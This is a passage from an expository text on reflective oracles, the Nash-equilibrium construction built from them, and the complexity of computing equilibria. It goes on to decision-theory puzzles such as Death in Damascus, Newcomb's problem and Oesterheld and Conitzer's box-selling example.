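The argument about D does not rule out computable oracles that cover fewer programs. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes explicitly computable oracles that answer only about programs with sufficiently short running times. D is not a counterexample to these, because calculating such an oracle's answer about D must take longer than the time limit, so D falls outside the class of programs the oracle has to predict.

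## Making choices with the oracle, and the link to Nash equilibrium

A reflective oracle predicts what a program will do, but a program choosing an action needs to compare what would happen under each option. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this comparison into a single question about a probability, which the oracle can answer.

Their agent follows *causal decision theory*, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility, counting only the effects the action would cause. For a robot inside a simulated world, this means replacing the output of its decision-making component with each possible action in turn, leaving everything else unchanged, and simulating what follows.

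### One question per choice

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Its *world program* W takes an action a and returns the outcome that a would cause. W may flip coins, consult the oracle and contain other agents. It can also represent the agent's uncertainty about the world by first drawing a hypothesis at random. A table assigns each outcome a utility, a rational number from 0 to 1, and u(a) is the expected utility of action a.

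The agent cannot safely estimate u(0) and u(1) by running W many times, because two agents that did this would simulate each other forever. Instead, it writes down a program E, which works as follows.

1. E runs W once with action 1 and once with action 0, and looks up the utility of each outcome.
2. It takes the utility from action 1, subtracts the utility from action 0, adds 1 and divides by 2.
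3. It outputs 1 with the resulting probability, and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over the chance events in W, E outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 exactly when u(1) is above u(0). The agent asks the oracle whether the probability that E outputs 1 is above or below 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is "above" and action 0 if it is "below".

Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a world that pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If utility is dollars divided by 20, then u(0) is 1 and u(1) is 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. A reflective oracle answers "below", and the agent takes the $20. The agent never runs E. It only makes one oracle call, so it always stops, and other programs can safely include it in their simulations.

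An oracle is *reflective on* a question if it meets the two conditions for that question. The oracle is reflective on the agent's question exactly when the agent always takes an action with the highest expected utility. The proof compares the two requirements in each possible case:

- If u(1) is above u(0), E's probability is above 1/2. The oracle must always answer "above", and the agent must always take action 1. These are the same requirement, because the agent's action is the oracle's answer.
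- If u(1) is below u(0), the oracle must always answer "below" and the agent must always take action 0, which again coincide.
- If u(1) equals u(0), the oracle may answer with any odds, and the agent may take either action with any odds.

An agent with more than two actions can compare them in sequence, using one oracle call per comparison. It compares action 1 with action 0, keeps one of them, compares action 2 with the one it kept, and so on. If actions 0, 1 and 2 are worth 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the program for the first comparison outputs 1 with probability 0.65, so the agent keeps action 1. When it compares action 2 with action 1, the probability is 0.45, so it still keeps action 1.

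If all three actions were equally good, the agent could still end up with any mixture of them. For example, it would take each with probability 1/3 if the oracle picked between actions 0 and 1 with even odds and then picked action 2 over the result with probability 1/3.

### Several agents in one world

With n agents, a program F takes one action from each agent and returns an outcome. Agent i's world program computes the outcome of an action by running F with that action in agent i's place and calling the other agents' programs to get their actions. Each of those programs makes one oracle call about its own version of E. The text of E₁ therefore refers to E₂, which refers back to E₁. This is harmless because programs can contain each other's text and no agent runs another's E.

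F defines a game in which agent i's payoff from a list of actions is the expected utility of the outcome. Agent i takes action 1 with probability sᵢ, which is also the probability that the oracle answers "above" to agent i's question. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the mixed strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on all n questions.

The proof applies the single-agent result to each agent in turn. Separate oracle calls are independent, so the other agents' actions in agent i's world program follow their actual mixed strategies. Eᵢ therefore compares the payoffs of agent i's two actions against those strategies. The oracle is reflective on agent i's question exactly when agent i uses only actions that are best against them. The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when this holds for every agent.

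Every reflective oracle therefore produces an equilibrium. Every equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle, at least if F doesn't consult the oracle. Given any equilibrium, we can have the oracle answer "above" to each agent's question with that agent's equilibrium probability. These answers determine the output probabilities of all the E programs, and the oracle is reflective on the n questions because the strategies are in equilibrium. The existence theorem for reflective oracles then guarantees that we can extend the oracle to all other questions without changing these answers.

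Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both pick a side with even odds. The drivers' programs are the same in all three cases, and the oracle determines which equilibrium they play. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to games with many rounds, where the oracle can supply each player with a best response to the others' strategies.

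### A worked game

In this game, Row gets 1 if both players show heads, 0.5 if both show tails, and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row shows tails | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |

Let heads be action 1 for both players, and let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. Row's expected payoff is q from heads and 0.5(1 − q) from tails, so Row's E outputs 1 with probability (q − 0.5(1 − q) + 1)/2, which simplifies to 0.25 + 0.75q. Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from heads and p from tails, so Column's E outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.

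Suppose the oracle answers "above" with probability 1/2 to Row's question and 1/3 to Column's, so that p = 1/2 and q = 1/3.

| Player | Heads pays | Tails pays | E outputs 1 with probability | Permitted odds of "above" | Actual odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Any | 1/2 |
| Column | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Any | 1/3 |

Both probabilities equal the threshold exactly, so the oracle meets its conditions on both questions, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

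The table permits any odds for each question, but changing either player's odds breaks the condition on the other player's question. If the oracle used even odds for Column, Row's E would output 1 with probability 0.625, so the oracle would have to answer "above" to Row every time. Row would then always show heads, so Column's E would never output 1 and Column would always show tails, contradicting the even odds. In general, p must be 1 if q is above 1/3 and 0 if q is below it, while q must be 0 if p is above 1/2 and 1 if p is below it. Only p = 1/2 and q = 1/3 satisfy these requirements.

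### From games back to oracles

The construction also works in reverse, so one can find an oracle's answers by solving a game. Take a set of n questions, where question i is whether a program Mᵢ outputs 1 with probability above pᵢ. The set is *closed* if these programs consult the oracle only about questions in the set. It is *bounded* if, for some number B, none of the programs ever makes more than B calls to the oracle. A program that repeats a question until the answer is "below" would make the set unbounded.

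For any finite, closed and bounded set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions. Each question has a *main player*, whose probability of choosing action 1 represents the oracle's probability of answering "above". For main player i, action 0 has a payoff of pᵢ, and action 1 has an average payoff of P(Mᵢ), the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1. Any equilibrium meets the conditions for a reflective oracle, because the main player must choose action 1 if P(Mᵢ) is above pᵢ and action 0 if it is below, and may mix if they are equal.

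The remaining step is to give action 1 the right payoff. Mᵢ may call the oracle several times about the same question, and each call needs an independent answer, but a player makes only one choice per game. The construction therefore adds B *copy players* for each main player. Each copy chooses independently of the main player and the other copies, but with the same probability. Fallenstein and colleagues write P(Mᵢ) as a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, then replace each power with a product of separate copies' choices.

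For example, the earlier program asks about itself twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are "above", so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − a², where a is the probability of "above". With one question and two calls, the game has five players. Action 0 gives the main player 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 if both copies choose action 1, and 1 otherwise. If all three choose action 1 with probability a, the main player is indifferent when 1 − a² = 0.5, so a is 1/√2, as before. Without copies, the table would have to use the main player's own choice as both answers. Action 1 would then always give 0, so the main player would never choose it.

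A variant of matching pennies makes each copy player copy the main player. Each copy player has an opponent, the *auxiliary player*. The copy player gets 1 for matching the auxiliary player. The auxiliary player gets 1 for matching the main player when the copy player does not. All other payoffs to these two players are 0.

Let m and c be the probabilities that the main player and the copy player choose action 1. The auxiliary player's payoff from action 0 is (1 − m)c, the probability that the main player chooses 0 and the copy player chooses 1. Its payoff from action 1 is m(1 − c). The first payoff minus the second is c − m.

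- If c were above m, the auxiliary player would always choose action 0. The copy player would match it by always choosing 0, so c would be 0 and could not be above m.
- If c were below m, the auxiliary player would always choose action 1, and so would the copy player. Then c would be 1 and could not be below m.

Therefore c equals m in every equilibrium. The game has n main players, nB copy players and nB auxiliary players, for a total of n(2B + 1).

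For these sets of questions, the existence proof can use Nash's theorem instead of the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem that the general proof needs. Any method for finding equilibria also finds the oracle's answers. The two questions in the worked game form a closed set, and each player's E makes two calls, so the construction turns them into a game with ten players. In any equilibrium of that game, the two main players choose action 1 with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3.

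### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The agents do almost no computation because the oracle does it for them. Calculating the oracle's answers to a group of agents' questions requires finding an equilibrium of their game.

*PPAD* is the class of search problems that captures this difficulty. Its defining problem concerns a huge network of one-way paths and loops, in which no two paths meet. A small program calculates which points come before and after any given point. Given a point where one path begins, the task is to find any other point where a path begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the given path has an end. Following the path always works eventually, but if each point has a 300-bit label, the path may be up to 2³⁰⁰ points long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, finds an equilibrium by following such a path and can take exponentially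 many steps.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a game with four or more players is *PPAD-complete*, meaning that it is in the class PPAD and is as hard as any problem in that class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved the same for two players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that for two-player games with n actions the problem remains PPAD-complete even if players may fall short of their best responses by 1/n, or by 1 over any fixed power of n. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including computing approximate Brouwer fixed points.

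The hardness proofs use small groups of players, much like the copy players, that add, compare or copy probabilities and together form a circuit. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the resulting equilibria as gate-by-gate simulations of the circuits that define the network of paths.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that the better-known label "NP-complete" does not fit here because it applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The essay also argues that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters for economic policy should think the same about how hard they are to find. This applies equally to forecasts. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a consistent forecast exists for a thousand interacting thresholds, but we may have no practical way to calculate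 it.

Finding an equilibrium is much easier in two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because linear programming can do it in polynomial time. Matching pennies, the game that ruled out perfect deterministic prediction, is one of these, so it is easy to solve once randomisation is allowed.

### Irrational odds

For games with three or more players, the results about PPAD allow a tiny error, because the exact probabilities may be irrational. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2025) gives a three-player game in which each player has two actions and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2. Its only equilibrium uses the probabilities (7 − √13)/6, (7 + √13)/18 and (√13 − 3)/2, which are about 0.566, 0.589 and 0.303.

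Every game with three players and two actions each has an equilibrium that can be expressed using square roots. With four players, even higher roots may not be enough. Orzech and Rinard give a four-player game with one equilibrium, in which the players choose their first action with probabilities of about 0.529, 0.846, 0.523 and 0.320. These numbers solve equations of degree six and can't be written using only fractions and roots. Orzech and Rinard also construct such games for every larger number of players, in some cases by adding a pair of players who must use the same probabilities as an existing player.

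### Allowing a margin of error

In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by switching. An oracle can produce one if it may randomise whenever a probability is close to the threshold, not just when they are equal. If it may randomise within 0.05 of 1/2, an agent may take an action that is worse by up to 0.1, because E halves the difference between the two payoffs. In the worked game, p can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, and q anything from about 0.27 to 0.4. With such a margin, irrational odds are never necessary. The usual definition of an approximate equilibrium is slightly looser, because it also allows a player to occasionally take a much worse action.

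Computer scientists study the same kind of margin in *generalised circuits*, networks of gates that output numbers from 0 to 1 and may feed back into themselves. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) defines a comparison gate with a tolerance τ. The gate must output at least 1 − τ if its first input is more than τ below its second, and at most τ if its first input is more than τ above its second. Otherwise it may output anything. If we set the second input to 0.5 and connect the output to the first input, the gate becomes a liar program whose output must be within τ of 0.5, provided τ is below 1/4.

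The general problem remains hard even with a moderate tolerance. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) proved that solving these circuits is PPAD-complete for every fixed tolerance below 1/6 and takes polynomial time at 1/6 or above.

For two-player games, an older method provides some relief. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that if each player has N actions and payoffs run from 0 to 1, some ε-approximate equilibrium uses only about (log N)/ε² actions per player. Searching through all such small sets takes about N to the power (log N)/ε², so halving ε quadruples the exponent. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showed that essentially no faster method exists as ε shrinks, given two conjectures:

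- The *PCP-for-PPAD* conjecture states that generalised circuits remain PPAD-hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail.
- *PPAD-ETH* states that the path problem takes exponential time, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Deng, Li and colleagues note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) that OpenAI reported a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in a preprint. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT, with a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also posted a refutation. Deng and colleagues point out that these results do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, the similar conjecture for PPAD. The new algorithms reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors, which PPAD-ETH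 already allows.

Deng and colleagues show that finding even a very rough approximate equilibrium can be hard with more players. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, every strategy profile is a 1-approximate equilibrium. For two players, a polynomial-time method achieves an ε of about 0.31. But if PPAD-ETH holds, then for any fixed ε below 1, even 0.99, there is some number of players for which no polynomial-time method finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in every game.

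### Whether players are still special

A classical description of a game begins with a list of players, although Fallenstein and colleagues remark that real-world players are physical objects, just as rocks and clouds are. Their agents don't need such a list. Suppose we replace Column in the worked game with a weighted coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Row decides as before, without having to establish whether it faces a coin or a player. Its E now outputs 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, so Row shows tails, which has an expected payoff of 0.35, compared with 0.3 for heads. An equilibrium arises when the world contains other agents of the same kind.

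On this basis, Fallenstein and colleagues claim to provide a foundation for classical game theory that does not treat players as special. The construction also explains why an indifferent player uses the right odds. The player acts on the oracle's answer, without selecting any odds and usually without being able to tell that it is indifferent. The oracle's odds are right because other odds would make some of its answers false. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with an existing requirement that choices be *ratifiable*, meaning that a choice still looks best given that one has made it.

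The claim holds for how each agent reasons, but the equilibrium depends on all of them using the same oracle. Suppose two drivers are approaching each other. One uses a reflective oracle with which both would keep left, and the other uses one with which both would keep right. Each driver correctly predicts what the other's program would do if it used that driver's own oracle. Because the programs use different oracles, one driver keeps left, the other keeps right, and they collide.

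Wyeth and colleagues say that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. It therefore serves the same purpose as Aumann and Brandenburger's assumption that the players know each other's conjectures. Fallenstein and colleagues don't explain how players come to share an oracle, just as Aumann and Brandenburger didn't explain how players acquire that knowledge.

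*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that agents with different priors can share a single reflective oracle. The equilibrium theorem, however, requires each agent's world program to contain the programs the other agents actually use, and agents that are still learning about each other cannot assume this.

The theorem also requires the oracle's answers to be independent. Suppose the oracle answered both players' questions in matching pennies with a single coin toss. Each player would show heads with probability 0.5, and both E programs would output 1 with probability 0.5, so every answer would have permissible odds. But the pennies would always match, and the second player would always lose. That player could win half the time by always showing heads, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

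No ordinary program can replace a full reflective oracle, so Fallenstein and colleagues have to assume that the laws of physics have access to one too. A finite, closed and bounded set of questions doesn't require a full oracle. Someone can solve the corresponding game in advance and give every agent the same table of odds. Each agent then looks up its question and tosses a private coin with the listed odds, which are only as accurate as the solution.

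## Deciding when your own choice has been predicted

A shared table of odds protects agents only if nobody can predict their coin tosses. Philosophers study a harder case, in which someone has already predicted a person's choice and may have predicted the coin toss too.

### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) introduced the standard example. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that they have an appointment tomorrow. His appointment book, which he filled in weeks ago and which has never been wrong, names either Damascus or Aleppo. She dies if she is in that city tomorrow and survives if she is in the other. If she leans towards staying, the book probably names Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but if she leans towards leaving, Damascus looks safer.

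Suppose survival is worth 10 to her, death is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo reduces the value of either outcome by 1. Let d be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying has an expected value of 10d, and going has an expected value of 10(1 − d) − 1, or 9 − 10d. The two are equal when d is 0.45. She should stay if d is higher and go if it is lower.

If Death predicts accurately, d is also the probability that she goes to Aleppo. Her response to a forecast therefore drops from 1 to 0 at 0.45, as the liar program's does at 0.5. The only consistent forecast is that she goes with probability 0.45, which makes both options worth 4.5.

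This calculation follows causal decision theory, which uses the same value of d for both options because her choice cannot change what Death wrote. *Evidential decision theory* instead evaluates each option using the probabilities she would have if she learned that she had taken it. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (Weirich 2015), a review of a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, describes the dispute as aiming for good effects versus aiming for good news. If Death is always right, going to Aleppo is worth −1 on the evidential view and staying is worth 0. An evidential theorist therefore stays in Damascus, expecting to die but saving the fare. The circle is not a problem for this theory, because each option's value already takes the prediction into account.

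### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea of a ratifiable choice in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* to defend a form of evidential decision theory. Joyce (2011) gives a causal version in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. In this version, a choice must still maximise causal expected utility once the agent has irrevocably decided on it.

| The traveller's decision | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of going | Value of staying |
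|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | −1 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Go with probability 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Neither definite choice is ratifiable, but the mixture is. According to Joyce, William Harper, Paul Weirich and Jordan Howard Sobel hold that a rational person can choose only ratifiable acts, which would leave the traveller only the mixture. Joyce disagrees, and thinks she may do anything she likes once she has deliberated properly.

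### Deliberation that settles

Brian Skyrms modelled such deliberation in 1990. At each stage, the agent works out the expected utility of every act, given her current beliefs. She then becomes somewhat more confident that she will do the acts that are better than average, and less confident that she will do the others. These changes affect what she believes about the world, so she calculates again. Deliberation ends when another round would not change her beliefs.

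Joyce describes a rule that sets an act's new probability to its old probability multiplied by its expected utility and divided by the average expected utility. The worst outcome must have a utility of 0, so we add 1 to all the traveller's payoffs. If her current probability of going is p, her new probability is 10p/(1 + 20p). Starting from 0.2, she moves to 0.4, then 0.444 and 0.449, and approaches 0.45. If at each stage she instead became certain that she would do whatever looked best, she would alternate between the two cities forever.

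Joyce argues that causal decision theory already requires this process. He compares someone who acts on her first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. The traveller's inclination to go is evidence she already has about where Death is, so she should take it into account before she acts.

In *No Regrets* (2007), Arntzenius reaches the same fixed point from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that a fixed point exists whenever the rule for revising beliefs is continuous and there are finitely many acts and situations. The rule above has one unwanted fixed point, because an act with probability 0 stays at 0 however attractive it becomes. Arntzenius excludes such cases by requiring each revision to increase the combined probability of the acts that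 are better than average. The adjustment in Nash's 1951 proof meets this requirement.

The fixed point can be far from even odds. In an example due to Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 if he is not one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He is initially 99% sure that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would press the button are psychopaths, and that nobody else is. Once he decides to press, the value of pressing falls to −89. The two options are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 0.10, that he will press. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but with those credences pressing would still be worth 1.)

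### Coins and credences

The traveller's 0.45 could be the bias of a coin she tosses, or it could be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, with no coin involved.

Arntzenius prefers to treat a mixed decision as ending one's deliberation with certain credences about what one will do, rather than as using a chance device. People rarely have a suitable device in their heads, he says, and a person who did have one would face a different problem, with a separate option for every possible setting of the device. Decision theory can then be used to evaluate the credences but not to determine which act is rational, a result he calls "odd, to say the least". His view also requires people to have credences about their own pending choices, which some decision theorists, such as Isaac Levi, consider incoherent.

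This view connects the traveller's problem to game theory. Suppose several players start with the same credences about what everyone will do, treat the players' actions as independent, and know how each of the others revises beliefs. Skyrms showed that the points where their deliberations settle are exactly the Nash equilibria. Aumann and Brandenburger also treat mixed strategies as beliefs, but Skyrms adds an account of how the players could arrive at them.

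A traveller's credences about his own choice do not protect him from Death, though tossing a coin might. Suppose many travellers each reach a credence of 0.45 that they will go to Aleppo, 45% of them go there, and Death foresees every choice. They all die, and their average payoff is −0.45, although each valued both options at 4.5. Their credences are correct only relative to what they know about themselves, much like the probabilities assigned to sentences that mention their own probability.

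Joyce accepts this. When the traveller has used all her evidence, she has no reason to prefer either city, so she may pick either one. She knows she will regret her choice, because it will be evidence that Death is waiting there. But Joyce says a regret is warranted only if it would survive learning all the facts. Before choosing, the traveller assigns a probability of 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo and 0.55 to his being in Damascus. Her expected utilities already take both possibilities into account, so Joyce thinks that treating regret as a further objection would count it twice.

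He holds to this even if the predictor is almost never wrong. An evidential theorist will reply that the traveller can use Death's record now, before she picks. Both sides agree that she will probably die in whichever city she picks, and that her choice does not cause Death to be there. They disagree about which of these facts should guide her.

Harper's view is closer to ordinary randomisation. He says that a person who settles on these credences "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", and so goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that in many such cases the appeal to mixed decisions depends on miscalculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends Joyce's account instead.

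### Predictors who foresee the coin

If the traveller tosses a coin, her average payoff depends on what Death can foresee. The table gives that payoff for three probabilities of going to Aleppo.

| What Death does | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees her odds and draws his own city with the same odds | 4.5 | 4.5125 | 4.5 |
| Foresees her odds and waits in the likelier city | 4.05 | 4.275 | 4.5 |
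| Foresees how the coin lands | −0.45 | −0.475 | −0.5 |

In the first row, Death behaves like a program that predicts the oracle-based agent by running its code, since each call to the oracle gets a fresh answer. The fixed point, a 0.45 probability of going to Aleppo, has a slightly lower average payoff than a probability of 0.475. But a traveller who uses 0.475 has a reason to go against the coin when it comes up Aleppo. Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.475, so going is worth 4.25 and staying is worth 4.75. If Death foresees that she would stay, he waits for her in Damascus. At 0.45 she has no reason to switch however the coin lands, though she has no positive reason to follow it either.

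In the second row, Death is an opponent who does his best to catch her, so she should use even odds.

In the third row, the coin doesn't help her. If it lands on Aleppo, that is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so she again has a reason to stay. If she then stays, Death has foreseen that too. Her best average payoff is 0, which she can get by staying in Damascus without tossing the coin.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a person may take two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, or only the opaque one. The transparent box contains $1,000. An extremely reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box. It has left the box empty if it predicted anything else, including that the person would decide by tossing a coin. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because this yields $1,000 more whatever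 the opaque box contains. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box because people who do so almost always get $1,000,000.

No instability arises here, because taking both boxes is the better choice on the causal view whatever the prediction was, and so is ratifiable. But a person could gain by randomising if the being filled the opaque box whenever the person was more likely than not to take it alone. Someone who took it alone with probability 0.51, and otherwise took both, would receive $1,000,490 on average, more than someone certain to take it alone. Nozick prevented this by stipulating that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts a random choice. Tossing a fair coin then yields only $500 on average.

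A rule that penalises all randomising is discontinuous, since it treats a probability of 0.999 differently from certainty. In Death in Damascus, such a rule can remove the fixed point. Suppose Death sends assistants to both cities unless the traveller's probability of going is 0 or 1. If she randomises, she will die in either city, so she would do better to stay and save the fare. But if she is certain to stay, Death waits only in Damascus, and she would do better to go.

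Arntzenius acknowledges that his existence proof does not cover predictors who react discontinuously to a person's credences. He replies that the laws of physics are plausibly continuous, in which case no physical predictor could react this way. If the chance that Death covers both cities instead rises steeply but continuously from zero as the traveller becomes less certain of her choice, a fixed point exists. At one such fixed point, she is almost certain that she will stay, and both options are worth almost nothing because she is unlikely to survive either.

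Other agents cannot randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a deterministic program whose source code the predictor has.

### Paying for a coin

In Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), the journey is free, but a merchant offers, for a small fee, to let a fair coin toss decide the traveller's destination. Death can predict whether she will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

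*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) sets out the argument. If Death is in Aleppo with probability d, going there is worth 10(1 − d) and staying is worth 10d. These average 5, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends paying, whatever the traveller believes about where Death is. Evidential decision theory values each city at about 0 and would pay any fee below 5. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that she should pay a small fee, and concludes that causal decision theory is false.

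Lu, who defends the causal theory, asks why an agent would pay for a coin when she could toss one of her own or, as Harper suggests, reason herself into becoming a chance device. Lu also questions how Death could predict an agent who cannot randomise for free, since even a perfect simulation of her reasoning would end with her evenly torn between the cities. But something must eventually break the tie, and it may not be random even if the agent can't predict it. If she always breaks ties by picking the city that comes first in the alphabet, Death can predict her choice perfectly with a simulation that includes this habit.

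Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, and the gadget clearly helps. In the second, he chooses a side beforehand and closes his eyes, and Lu thinks the gadget is pointless. Lu suspects that people who would pay the merchant are imagining the first case. But if the goalkeeper in the second case also saves 99% of ordinary kicks, kickers who use the gadget will score far more often than those who don't, so the same disagreement arises again and the comparison doesn't settle it.

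In *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats the toss and the tie-break as two chance devices and asks which of them Death can foresee. A first analysis gives these average payoffs:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the toss | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
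| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential theorist does better only in the third case, which Ahmed assumes. The causal theorist's advantage in the first two is less secure, because an evidential theorist who could deliberately leave the choice to an unforeseeable tie-break would do so and would also score 5.

Schwarz argues that causal decision theory does not recommend indecision in the third case. If the traveller knows that Death foresees how she will break the tie, being undecided is worth 0 to her, and either city looks better than that. But she cannot settle on a city, because the other would then look better, and she cannot settle on tossing the coin, because going straight to a city would save the fee, so no state is stable. He suggests that the theory either gives no recommendation here or needs a further rule for comparing unstable states, and notes that deciding to toss the coin has the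 highest value among them.

He also tries to weaken the intuition behind the example by supposing that tossing the coin would injure her. An evidential theorist would toss it even if she lost both arms as a result, provided that this was less bad than an even chance of death. But if she is confident that she will toss the coin, Death's location no longer depends on a prediction of where she will go, and walking to Aleppo without tossing it would give her the same chance of survival and spare her arms.

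*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) offers another defence for a version without the fee. When the traveller is evenly torn, she thinks she has a 0.5 chance of surviving in Aleppo, but only because she doesn't know whether Death is there. Her real chance is either 0 or 1. The coin would make it 0.5. That would help her if she is doomed and hurt her if she is safe, and she considers the two equally likely. An evidential decision theorist would reply that travellers who refuse the coin are nearly always doomed.

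### Selling boxes to causal theorists

Newcomb's problem has not settled the dispute, partly because causal theorists can say that the opaque box was already empty and they took the only money available, the $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case in which a causal theorist could lose nothing by declining a deal but accepts it and loses money.

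A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so the box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3. That box is worth $0.75 on average, so the seller makes an average of $0.25 per sale.

A causal theorist buys a box anyway. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. He therefore expects that box to contain at least $1.50, and expects a profit of at least $0.50 from buying it. An evidential theorist expects to lose $0.25 on either box, so he buys nothing.

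Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and, reasoning as an outsider would, expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the sale, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

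The seller does not need to be a good predictor. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he takes is worth only $0.945 on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

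The obvious defence is to choose a box by tossing a fair coin. Its success again depends on what the seller can foresee.

| What the seller does | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|
| Cannot foresee the toss, and fills one box | gains $0.50 |
| Foresees how the coin lands 75% of the time | loses $0.25 |
| Foresees that he will toss a coin, and leaves both boxes empty | loses $1 |

A causal theorist who is indifferent between the boxes need not toss a coin, and if he breaks ties alphabetically he still loses money. Requiring ratifiable choices would force him to randomise, but this requirement fails against the seller in the last row, because each option gives him a reason to switch to another. If he plans to toss a coin, both boxes are empty and he should buy nothing. If he plans to buy nothing, both are probably full and he should buy one. If he plans to buy a particular box, the other is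 better.

A buyer who expects the seller to leave both boxes empty may decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a seller who can see whether the buyer tosses a coin and who empties the boxes if he does. Tossing now causes a loss, so a causal decision theorist goes back to choosing a box directly, and loses $0.25 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss two ways of changing the theory. The buyer could follow whatever plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then avoid paying the $0.20, but he would still take the loss when there is only a single offer. Or he could judge each purchase by the worst of several probability distributions, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is. He would then decline both boxes but still take both in Newcomb's problem. They conclude that their example is devastating for the orthodox theory, though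 not for every theory that takes both boxes.

### Playing safe

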